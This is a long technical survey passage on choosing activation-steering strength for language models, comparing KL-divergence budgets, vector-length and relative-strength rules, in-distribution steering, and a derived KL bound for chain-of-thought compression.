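# Calibrating activation steering strength by KL divergence from unsteered outputs

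## Steering strength and what KL divergence measures

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector, called the steering vector, to the model's intermediate activations as it runs, without changing the weights or the prompt. Researchers have used the method to strengthen or weaken sycophancy, refusal, truthfulness and positive sentiment. The vector's direction determines which behaviour changes, and its length, which someone has to choose, determines by how much.

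The choice of steering strength matters most when people compare steering vectors. If vector A makes a model more truthful than vector B does, A may point in a better direction, or the experimenter may have applied A more strongly. Telling these apart requires a rule for when two vectors are applied with equal strength. One candidate rule is to scale every vector until it moves the model's predictions equally far from its unsteered predictions. This distance is usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the fixed amount of divergence is called a KL budget. Whether a KL budget compares interventions more fairly than equal vector length does depends a good deal on what KL divergence measures and on the text used to measure it.

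### From activations to next-token probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. To compute them, the model first produces a real number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because their ratios depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is higher than another's by δ is e^δ times as probable.

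A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, carries one running vector per token from the input to the logits, called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual-stream vector after a given layer as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. At the end, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to produce the logits. Because layers don't overwrite the stream, a vector inserted at layer 13 is still there at the last layer, along with its effects on the outputs of the layers in between.

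The best-known recipe for a steering vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They start from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite. Each question becomes two prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the end. They run the model on both, record the residual stream at the answer letter at a chosen layer, and subtract. The steering vector is the average of these differences over the whole dataset:

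v = mean over questions of [ a(question, answer showing the behaviour) − a(question, opposite answer) ]

Here a(·) is the recorded activation. Because both prompts in a pair contain the same question, subtracting their activations cancels most of what is specific to that question. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an earlier method, Activation Addition, which used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Averaging over hundreds of pairs makes the vector less noisy.

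To steer, Panickssery and colleagues add a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at every token position after the user's prompt:

h ← h + cv

The multiplier c sets the steering strength, and a negative c pushes towards the opposite behaviour. With a multiplier of 1 at layer 13 of Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility (roughly, accepting changes that developers want to make) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 test questions. With the same multiplier, the sycophancy score fell from 0.63 to 0.60, although the steering was meant to raise it. The same multiplier can therefore have different effects on different behaviours, even at one layer of one model.

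Small steering strengths leave the behaviour unchanged, while large ones degrade the text. Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers because both human readers and GPT-4 found that larger ones made open-ended answers worse. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why, first in a simplified model and then in experiments on eleven language models. As c grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and falls again. In the simplified model, tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that express it, which leaves a range of strengths where the target tokens are becoming more likely and the distribution hasn't yet collapsed onto a few tokens. Far beyond that range, cv is much larger than everything else in the residual stream. The final normalization limits the total length, so the logits settle at values that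 depend on v alone, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards "joy" at strength 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

The older way to find the usable range of steering strengths is to measure the length of the scaled steering vector cv, either on its own or relative to the activations around it. KL divergence instead measures how much steering changes the model's output distribution.

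### KL divergence and its direction

Let p be the unsteered next-token distribution for some text and q the steered one. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over all tokens y in the vocabulary. In words: draw tokens from the unsteered model, and average how much log-probability steering has taken away from them. The result is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

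Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to each of two tokens. Shifting the probabilities to 57/43 gives a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, a shift to 65/35 gives 0.05, and a shift to 71/29 gives 0.1. Most published budgets are in this range.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that KL(p ‖ q) becomes very large when q gives low probability to events that are likely under p, while KL(q ‖ p) becomes very large when q gives high probability to events that are unlikely under p. KL(unsteered ‖ steered) therefore rises sharply when the vector suppresses tokens the model would normally have used, but only slightly when it promotes tokens the model would almost never have used.

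KL(unsteered ‖ steered) penalizes nonsense tokens only mildly. Suppose steering moves a share s of the probability onto one nonsense token and shrinks all the others in proportion. The divergence is then about −ln(1 − s), however unlikely the token was before steering. A limit of 0.1 nats allows s = 0.095, so the steered model could produce the token about once every ten or eleven steps. If the token's unsteered probability was one in a million, KL(steered ‖ unsteered) for the same change is about 1.0 nat. This is a reason to prefer KL(steered ‖ unsteered) when the main worry is garbled text.

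Most calibration work still uses KL(unsteered ‖ steered). One practical advantage is that it averages over the unsteered model's predictions, which are the same for every vector being compared.

### Where to measure it

A next-token distribution depends on the preceding text, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text the experimenter used and which tokens they summed over. There are three common choices.

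The most direct option is to measure KL on the task's own inputs, over the full vocabulary. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, using sentences that call for "is" or "are" as the next word. They alter the model's activations to push it towards the other verb form, then compute KL from the unaltered to the altered distribution. This KL includes the intended change, so an intervention that only swaps "is" for "are" still has a sizeable KL and has to be scaled down to meet a KL budget.

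Zhang and colleagues therefore also compute a target-excluded KL. They remove the two answer tokens from both distributions, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compute the KL divergence between the rescaled distributions. For example, an unsteered model might assign probabilities of 0.60 to "is", 0.30 to "are", 0.06 to "was" and 0.04 to "were". If steering swaps the probabilities of the answer tokens, "is" and "are", and leaves the others unchanged, the full KL is 0.3 × ln 2 ≈ 0.21 nats and the target-excluded KL is zero.

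Full KL equals the KL computed with all non-target tokens merged into one, plus the target-excluded KL multiplied by the unsteered probability of those merged tokens. In the example, the non-target tokens hold 10% of the probability, so the target-excluded KL contributes a tenth of its value to full KL. When the model is nearly sure that one of the two answers comes next, full KL on task inputs mostly measures the target effect.

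Target-excluded KL can also miss damage to the model's output. Suppose steering lowers the combined probability of "is" and "are" from 90% to 50%, and the other tokens gain in proportion. The model has become much worse at the sentence, but the target-excluded KL is still zero because removing the two verbs and rescaling the rest gives the same distribution as before. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same remove-and-rescale definition for verb forms such as "run" and "runs". Park and colleagues instead merge each such pair into one item and keep it in the distribution, which gives a KL of 0.37 nats in this example. Both approaches need a list of the tokens that express the target. Such a list exists for verb forms, but it's hard to see what it would contain for sycophancy.

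The remaining option is neutral text, meaning text unrelated to the target behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker average KL over sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using only the next-token distribution after each sentence. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), an audit procedure for claims about steering, uses a bank of neutral prompts that doesn't overlap with its behavioural data and measures KL over a fixed horizon of 16 tokens. Neutral-text KL mostly excludes the intended change, since a sycophancy vector has little to act on in Wikipedia sentences, and it requires no token list. It measures a side effect of steering, namely how much the vector disturbs the model on text unrelated to the target behaviour.

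The price is that the guarantee stops at the neutral text. Luo and colleagues call their matched budget conditional on the prompts, the token horizon and the model setting. Sadeghi and Becker warn that two vectors with equal neutral-text KL need not disrupt the task itself equally. And since the two groups measure at different positions in different text, 0.1 nats in one protocol and 0.1 nats in the other aren't the same quantity, even though both go by the name of KL on neutral text. (How to add up KL over a whole response is a further complication.)

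### Finding the strength that meets a budget

The calibration procedure is much the same whatever the text. It starts with a fixed set of texts and a KL budget, runs the model unsteered, and stores the output distributions. It then runs the model with the vector at several trial strengths and computes the mean KL between the steered and unsteered distributions for each. Next, it finds two neighbouring strengths, one with a mean KL below the budget and one with a mean KL above it. It finds the final strength either by interpolating between these two or by bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half of the range that still contains the budget.

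Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) give the fullest description of the calibration procedure in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They compare several kinds of sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and they steer by adding to the features. For every method, task, training run and steering direction, they try a grid of logarithmically spaced strengths. They widen the grid until it brackets all their KL budgets (0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 nats per token) or the strengths reach a preset limit for numerical stability. They then interpolate linearly in the logarithm of the strength. They take the calibration texts from the development portion of each task's data and don't use the test portion until every setting is final.

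Passing activations through a sparse autoencoder changes the model's output even without steering, because the reconstruction is imperfect. Replacing a single layer's activations in this way shifted the output by 0.04 to 0.10 nats on average, depending on the method, which is as large as the KL budgets. Kaneko and colleagues therefore use the output of the same autoencoder pathway at strength zero as the unsteered baseline, and report the reconstruction error separately. If they had measured KL from the original model's output, the less accurate autoencoders would have used up much of their budget before any steering began.

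Sadeghi and Becker try six strengths and interpolate in the square root of KL between the two that bracket the budget. They estimate the steering effect at the budget from its values at those two strengths, without rerunning the model at the interpolated strength. Using the square root is sensible because KL grows as c² at small strengths c, so its square root grows linearly. Interpolating KL itself against log c is less accurate on a coarse grid. If KL is 0.02 nats at strength 1 and 0.08 at strength 2, interpolating the square root gives the correct strength for a budget of 0.05 nats, 1.58. Interpolating KL against log c gives 1.41, where the true KL is only 0.04. A finer grid reduces the interpolation error, and one extra run at the final strength would reveal it.

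Luo and colleagues run a bracketed search and accept any strength that gives a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 nats on neutral text. Because KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, the strengths at the two ends of that range differ by about 11%. The search doesn't use behaviour scores, so no one can tune the strength to make a favoured vector look better.

Papers set their KL budgets in different ways. Kaneko and colleagues chose round numbers that all their methods could reach. Sadeghi and Becker used whatever KL the mean-difference vector produced at one preset strength, separately for each model and concept. Zhang and colleagues set no common budget. For each input, they search for a coefficient between 0 and 2 that gives the altered intervention the same KL as a reference intervention on that input, and they count the input as unmatched if the search fails. Because this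 calibration uses the outputs being evaluated, they present it as a diagnostic of how far two interventions still disagree at equal KL, rather than a way to choose a strength in advance.

### The square law at small strengths

The square law deserves a derivation, because the case for KL budgets over equal lengths rests on it. Write λ for the final vector that meets the unembedding matrix and w_y for the matrix's row for token y. The logit of y is then w_y·λ, and

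ln p(y) = w_y·λ − A(λ), where A(λ) = ln Σ exp(w_y·λ)

Now let steering move λ to λ + Δ. Putting both log-probabilities into the definition of KL gives

KL = A(λ + Δ) − A(λ) − w̄·Δ

where w̄ is the average of the rows w_y, weighted by the unsteered probabilities. Park and colleagues start from this same identity. Since w̄ is also the gradient of A, the right-hand side is the Taylor expansion of A with its constant and linear terms taken out. What remains begins with the quadratic term, ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of A.

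Steering usually happens at an earlier layer, so Δ is what remains of cv after the later layers have processed it. For small c that is Δ ≈ cJv, and therefore

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv, with F = JᵀHJ

J, the Jacobian of the later layers, turns a small change at the steering layer into a change in the final vector. H, the Fisher matrix of the softmax, is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the current next-token probabilities, and it turns a change in the final vector into a change in the distribution. Wang and colleagues derive F in this form and call it the pullback Fisher metric because it carries the output's geometry back to the steering layer. The quantity vᵀFv is the variance, under the model's current probabilities, of the logit changes that one unit of v produces. If v raises all logits equally, this variance is zero and the distribution doesn't change.

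The order of the two distributions doesn't affect this leading term. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves the formula for the opposite order, KL(steered ‖ reference), by following a straight line from one set of logits to the other. The divergence equals the integral, from τ = 0 to 1, of τ times the variance of the logit change at point τ along the line. For a small step, the variance barely changes along the line, and the integral of τ gives the factor ½. For KL(unsteered ‖ steered), the weight is 1 − τ, which also integrates to ½. The worry about nonsense tokens therefore applies only to changes too large for the square law.

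Luo and colleagues draw the consequence for comparisons. Fixing the length of v leaves vᵀFv free, so two vectors of equal length can move the output by very different amounts. Fixing the budget at κ sets the strength to c = √(2κ / vᵀFv). The change in any behaviour score s is then approximately

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

where ∇s is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. What still varies from vector to vector is how much behaviour change each one gets per unit of output change. For someone who wants to know which direction is better, that is the right thing to leave free.

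The formula predicts KL well in real models when the push is small. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared predicted and measured KL in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, across eleven models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. With no fitted constant, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

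### Two tokens

A vocabulary of two tokens makes all of this computable by hand. Start at p = (0.5, 0.5) and let steering shift the logit difference by δ. The steered probabilities are 1/(1 + e^−δ) and 1/(1 + e^δ), and the definition of KL reduces to

KL = ln cosh(δ/2)

Two steering vectors of length one might shift the logit difference by different amounts, say 2 and 0.5 per unit of strength, perhaps because the later layers amplify the first direction and damp the second. At strength 1, their KL values are 0.434 and 0.031 nats, a ratio of 14. To bring each to 0.1 nats, the experimenter needs a strength of about 0.45 for the first vector and 1.82 for the second. Both then shift the logit difference by 0.91. Matching KL removes the entire difference between the vectors in this toy case because, with two tokens, a vector can change only the logit difference.

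The square law gives KL ≈ δ²/8 here. At strength 1, this is 0.031 for the weaker vector, which is correct to three decimals, and 0.5 for the stronger one, which is about 15% too high. At much larger δ, the exact KL, ln cosh(δ/2), approaches δ/2 − ln 2, which is linear in the strength.

Real models show something similar. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports KL between unsteered and steered outputs at multipliers of 5, 10 and 20, and straight lines fit well (R² above 0.93) for eight of ten steering pairs. Three points are weak evidence that the relationship is linear, and extrapolating from these fits is unreliable because one of the lines has an intercept of 13.69 nats at strength zero, where the true KL has to be zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the logits settle at fixed values as the strength grows, so the KL curve must eventually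 flatten. They also found that the model's prediction error on a million tokens of web text is quadratic near zero strength and then plateaus. Some vectors may therefore be unable to reach some KL budgets at any strength, and a search for the right c should measure KL at each step, using the square law at most for a first guess.

In the two-token case, the KL divergence produced by a given push also depends heavily on the model's confidence. A push of 1 on the logit difference gives 0.120 nats at (0.5, 0.5). At (0.99, 0.01), a push of 1 in favour of the unlikely token gives 0.0070 nats, about a seventeenth as much, because it only raises that token's probability from 1% to 2.7%. Reaching 0.1 nats takes a push of about 2.7 there, compared with 0.91 at (0.5, 0.5). Calibrating a vector like this one on text that the model predicts with high confidence therefore gives it roughly three times the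 strength it would get on text where the model is evenly split between two continuations, for the same KL target.

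## Setting strength by vector length or activation scale

Finding the strength that meets a KL budget takes several steered runs on a calibration text, and the result depends on that text. The older rules avoid both problems by setting the strength from the steering vector and the activations at the steering layer, without using the model's output.

### Raw multipliers and unit vectors

The simplest rule multiplies the mean-difference vector by a constant, often 1, without normalizing it first. The vector's length is the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of example, so a multiplier of 1 moves an activation from one average to the other. The same multiplier therefore changes activations more when the averages are farther apart.

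The distance between the two averages was about the right strength for one behaviour and far too small for another in tests by Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025). *In-Distribution Steering* used multiples of 1 and 1.5 times that distance as baselines for a more elaborate method on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The score is the share of failing answers that steering corrects or, if steering makes things worse, minus the share of good answers that it spoils. On an open-ended refusal test, a multiplier of 1 scored 0.84 on average and the elaborate method 0.86. The multiplier of 1 also gave lower perplexity than the elaborate method on all six models. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, and is usually high for garbled text. On a test of myopic reward, which is a preference for immediate reward over a better long-term outcome, a multiplier of 1 scored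 0.05 and the elaborate method 0.52.

The unit-vector rule divides each vector by its own length and multiplies by a constant, so every added vector has the same length. This norm matching makes sense for comparing vectors built by different methods at one layer, because their original lengths may reflect only the method. The length of a mean-difference vector depends on the data, while sparse autoencoder directions often have length 1 by convention.

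*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses a compromise: at each layer, it rescales the vectors for seven behaviours to their average length. The multiplier keeps roughly its old meaning, and no behaviour is steered more strongly just because its original vector was longer.

### How activation length varies

Vectors of equal length are not comparable across layers or models, because the length of the activations varies. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the analysed layers, the residual stream grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small (about 11% per layer), 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B (about 8%) and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base (about 33%). Moving a vector of fixed length five layers deeper therefore reduces its size relative to the stream to about a quarter of its earlier value in the Qwen model and about 70% in the Gemma model.

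Steering experiments show this effect. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in Gemma 2 2B, large coefficients hurt accuracy at early layers, where activations are short, and that later layers were generally better for steering. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense and aspect, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed much smaller raw strengths, between 5 and 25, than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose activations are generally longer. The same study found that the strength with which activations encoded the original tense also grew with depth, staying roughly constant as a fraction of activation length. If the model's own features grow with its activations, a vector meant to override one of those features has to grow as well.

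### Relative strength

These observations lead to the third rule, which fixes the added vector's length as a fraction of the typical activation length. Raj defines relative strength as

η = |α| m / r

where α is the multiplier, m is the length of the vector before multiplication, and r is the average length of unsteered activations at that layer.

For example, in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) steered layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where activations have a length of about 15. The vector had length 1 and the best multiplier was 8.5, so η = 8.5 × 1 / 15 ≈ 0.57. In that model, the activation length is close to the layer number, so the same η at layer 23 would take a multiplier of about 13. To compare layers, Raj fixes η at 0.20 and solves for α.

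A relative strength of 0.57 is a bigger intervention than it sounds. In a space with d dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/√d of the activation's length, or 1/64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Adding half the activation's length along one direction makes that component roughly thirty times its typical size.

Relative strength has a good mechanical argument behind it. In most current models, each block rescales its input to a standard length before processing it. If the activation and the added vector both double in length, the rescaled input stays the same, so the block's response depends on the ratio of their lengths.

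*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applies the rule separately to each token, adding α‖h‖ times a unit vector to the activation h. The experiments try every α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with identical code for four ways of finding the vector. According to the paper, α then "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model". The rule doesn't extend easily to competing methods that rotate the activation or interpolate towards a target, because their settings, an angle and a weight, have no obvious equivalent in α.

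The choice between a per-token length and a layer average matters because activation lengths can vary widely between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this variation three quarters of the way through seven models. At the last token of the prompt, the standard deviation was 8% of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Over all prompt tokens, it was 140% and 479%. The main cause is the first token, whose activation is disproportionately long in both families. If one token in a hundred is a hundred times as long as the rest, the average is about twice the ordinary length, and a calculated η of 0.25 is really about 0.5 for almost every token. Leaving out the first token or using the median avoids this error. Neither fix is enough for Gemma-2-9B-it, where the standard deviation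 is 53% of the mean even at the last prompt token. The per-token rule needs no average, but it adds an enormous vector to the first token, whereas a layer-wide rule barely changes that token.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, provide the best evidence that relative strength leads to better conclusions in practice. They steered five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. With a raw mean-difference vector and a fixed multiplier, the effect grew steadily with model size, suggesting that larger models were easier to steer. But the vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation length, with no clear relation to model size, so the models were steered at different relative strengths. After they switched to relative strength and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the trend was no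 longer statistically significant, though the data don't rule out a moderate one.

The false trend depended on both raw units and a crude measure of success, the probability of a single target token. When Wu and colleagues instead measured how far steering favoured the target concept over a control concept, the trend wasn't significant even with raw multipliers at a fixed layer.

They also tried the same relative strength, η = 1, at the same depth, two thirds of the way through each model. The share of concepts that passed their tests was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, from the smallest model to the largest. Choosing the layer and strength separately for each model raised these shares to between 0.71 and 1.00. Relative strength let them search the same scale in every model, but no single value worked for all five.

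### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre's project shows how narrow the useful range of steering strengths can be even within one model. In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model steered to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. Louapre tried to do the same with the Eiffel Tower, using the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature that activates on mentions of the tower.

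The search began with a grid of multipliers. For each one, the steered model answered 50 prompts, and a second language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for referring to the tower, following the instruction and being fluent. Louapre combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero.

Below a multiplier of 5, or a third of the typical activation length, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, while its fluency and instruction following fell quite abruptly. Above 10, or two thirds of the activation length, the output turned into gibberish such as a repeated letter E. The best multiplier, 8.5, is a little over half the activation length. On 400 further prompts, it produced a combined grade of 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model instructed to mention the tower.

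The best strength also depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model answered well as a large metal structure at a multiplier of 8 but produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. The typical activation length at layer 15 is a single number for both prompts, so a rule based on it alone would set the same strength for both.

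Steering strength for sparse-autoencoder features can also be set as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in training data. Anthropic reported using 5 to 10 times that value. For the Eiffel Tower feature, this would mean multipliers of about 24 to 48, but Louapre found that anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The best multiplier was 1.8 times the feature's highest activation. Half the activation length was a much better guess here, although one feature in one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

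Louapre then steered two and eight features at once. A grid over eight multipliers would have been far too large, so Louapre switched to Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next settings. Each multiplier could range from zero to the layer's number, which is about one activation length. The extra features helped only marginally.

For cases where the combined grade was zero and could not guide the search, Louapre added a measure that takes less compute and is based on the output. It measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, which is the cross-entropy part of KL(steered ‖ unsteered). Very low and very high values were both bad signs, so the search aimed for an intermediate value and little repetition.

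### Changing the angle and changing the length

Adding a vector to an activation changes its direction and usually increases its length. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two effects. They tested steering on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, one Llama base model and Gemma-2-9B-it.

Their measure of angle is the concept score γ, the cosine of the angle between an activation and the steering direction. It is 0 for an activation at right angles to the direction and 1 for one that points along it. If an activation of length r starts with score c, reaching score γ by addition takes a vector of length

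α = r ( γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c )

For an activation that starts at right angles to the steering vector, this simplifies to a relative strength of η = γ/√(1 − γ²). Reaching a score of 0.5 then requires η = 0.58, compared with 0.37 for an activation that starts at 0.2 and 0.77 for one that starts at −0.2. The same relative strength therefore turns activations by different amounts, depending on where they start.

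The activations encoded the concepts mainly in their direction rather than their length. Simple classifiers recognized the concepts almost as well after the researchers scaled every activation to length 1, but did little better than guessing when given only the length. On movie-review sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, accuracy was 92.5% with full activations, 92.4% with scaled ones and 53.4% with length alone.

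To test the effect of length, they rotated each activation to a chosen score and then either restored its original length or multiplied it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The table gives averages for the original length and 1.2 times that length. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model on Wikipedia text, and the task change is in percentage points. The second column comes from the formula above, for an activation that starts at right angles.

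| Concept score γ | Equivalent η | Perplexity ratio, length kept | Perplexity ratio, length × 1.2 | Task change, length kept | Task change, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a score of 0.7, the extra length reduces the rise in perplexity from 152-fold to 83-fold and changes the task result by little more than a point. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that angle controls the concept and length controls stability. They suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information unrelated to the concept. But the model is useless in practice at either perplexity. At a score of 0.3, which already gives most of the benefit of steering, length makes little difference.

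This account does not easily explain why ordinary CAA performed almost identically to a version that restores each activation's original length, since those two also differ only in length. The first token's unusually long activation might explain the discrepancy. A fixed vector barely turns that activation, whereas the rotation method turns it as far as all the others.

The more useful finding for choosing a strength is how sharply perplexity rises with η. Raising η from 0.31 to 0.58 adds less than a point to the task result but more than quadruples perplexity. Louapre's best setting, also near 0.57, came with a large loss of fluency.

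### Staying within the usual distribution

The length of the added vector measures how far an activation moves, regardless of direction. Activations naturally vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a step of the same length may be ordinary in one direction and never occur naturally in another. In-Distribution Steering, a method from Vogels and colleagues, accounts for this variation.

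They collect activations at the last prompt token for prompts where the model already shows the target behaviour, and for prompts where it doesn't. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v. They then compress the activations to the few directions that hold 40% of the variance, and describe the examples with the behaviour by their mean and covariance. Distance from that group is Mahalanobis distance, which counts in standard deviations along each direction. The cut-off ε is the distance that 95% of the group's own members fall within. For each token, the strength is

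α = the largest α for which distance(h + αv) ≤ ε

Take a one-dimensional example in which the target group has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the cut-off is about 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, and v = 2. An activation at 0 can move up to 4.96, which gives α = 2.48. An activation at 4 is already inside the group, so its α is only 0.48. In more dimensions, the condition is a quadratic inequality in α, and the method uses the larger root. If the line along v misses the group, the method uses the α that brings the activation closest to it. The method steers only at layers where v separates the two kinds of prompt well.

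On open-ended generation, In-Distribution Steering averaged 0.55 over six models and three behaviours on the score described earlier, compared with 0.32 for a raw multiplier of 1 and 0.27 for 1.5. Its average perplexity was 4.7, slightly above 4.3 for a multiplier of 1. An earlier adaptive method, MERA, pushes each activation until its component along v reaches a preset value. It scored 0.18 with a perplexity of 7.7, mostly because its text collapsed on the refusal test.

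In-Distribution Steering may owe part of its advantage over fixed multipliers to steering harder. For Gemma-2-2B, Vogels and colleagues report that strength averaged over all layers and tokens was 0.08 for a multiplier of 1 on every behaviour, while In-Distribution Steering used 0.12 on refusal, 0.21 on hallucination and 0.33 on myopic reward. The two methods tied on refusal, where their strengths were closest. On myopic reward, raising the multiplier to 1.5 produced another tie, with both methods scoring 0.22. A fixed multiplier tuned for each behaviour would have been a stronger baseline.

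The safeguard checks only the 40% of variance that the method keeps, so a steered activation can look normal in the compressed space and still be far from anything the model usually produces. The reference group is also an imperfect match, because it consists of last prompt tokens while the steering acts on tokens in the middle of an answer.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) sets steering strength based on the activation before steering. The strength is lower when the activation already aligns with the desired behaviour, and it eventually falls to zero as prompts become less like those in the contrastive data.

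### What these rules leave open

All of these rules take little compute, and none requires a steered run. A unit vector needs no data beyond the vector itself, while relative strength needs one unsteered pass to measure r. In-Distribution Steering needs labelled prompts, then calculates each strength with a formula. Relative strength and In-Distribution Steering also give some protection against activations that the model would never produce on its own.

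None of them measures how strongly the later layers respond to the direction. The square law for small strengths makes this visible. Writing the steering vector as ηr times a unit vector u gives

KL ≈ ½ η² r² uᵀFu

If the rest of the model responded only to an activation's direction, F would shrink as 1/r², and relative strength would cancel out the activation scale exactly. This holds after the last layer, where only the final normalization and the unembedding remain. At earlier layers it is approximate, because later blocks keep adding to the stream. If no later block reacted to it, a vector with η = 0.5 at the first analysed layer would make up only about 0.11 of the stream's final length in Qwen3-8B-Base, but about a third in Gemma-2-2B.

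Even where the scale cancels, uᵀFu varies with the direction u, as in the two-token example. Finding its value requires running the steered model or computing F.

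## Computing a strength from a bound on KL

Measuring KL takes at least one steered run for each strength tried. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) describes a way to calculate the strength from derivatives of the model instead. The method, Activation-Steered Compression (ASC), shortens the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The calculation aims to find the largest strength that keeps KL(unsteered ‖ steered) within a limit ε. Azizi and colleagues set ε at 0.001 nats, a tenth of the smallest limit that Kaneko and colleagues used.

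Azizi and colleagues built the steering vector from 50 maths questions, each with a long solution from the model itself and a concise, mostly symbolic one from GPT-4o. They ran the model on each question followed by each of its solutions, and recorded the residual stream at the final token. The steering vector v is the concise solution's activation minus the long one's, averaged over the questions. During generation, they add γv at one layer for every new token. In this section, γ is the steering strength and is unrelated to the concept score.

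### Deriving the bound

Let z(γ) be the list of logits at strength γ, one for each token in the vocabulary. The change in the logits splits into a linear part and a remainder that comes from curvature:

Δz = γz′(0) + r(γ)

Write a for the Euclidean length of z′(0), which is how fast the logits start to move. Write L for an upper limit on the length of the second derivative z″ anywhere between 0 and γ. The remainder is the integral of (γ − s)z″(s) from 0 to γ, so its length is at most ½Lγ². Adding the two parts gives

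‖Δz‖ ≤ aγ + ½Lγ²

The next step goes from logits to KL. As the derivation of the square law showed, KL(unsteered ‖ steered) is an integral along the straight line between the two sets of logits. The integrand is 1 − τ times the variance of the logit changes under the probabilities at point τ. The variance of any set of numbers is at most a quarter of the squared gap between the largest and the smallest, and here that squared gap is at most 2‖Δz‖². The variance therefore never exceeds ½‖Δz‖². Since 1 − τ integrates to ½,

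KL ≤ ¼‖Δz‖²

Putting the two inequalities together gives a polynomial in the strength:

KL ≤ ¼a²γ² + ¼aLγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴

### Solving for the strength

Azizi and colleagues drop the last term and set the rest equal to ε. With x = Lγ/a, this becomes

x³ + x² = β, where β = 4εL²/a⁴

The equation has one positive root, which gives a first strength γ_raw = ax/L. Dropping a positive term makes γ_raw slightly too large, so they shrink it with a safety factor:

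γ_max = max{ 0, (1 − Lγ_raw/4a) γ_raw }

They write the root with Cardano's formula for cubics and recommend taking the real branch of each cube root. This doesn't work when β is below 4/27, because the formula then contains the square root of a negative number. In that case, a program needs either complex arithmetic or the equivalent formula x = ⅔ cos(⅓ arccos(27β/2 − 1)) − ⅓.

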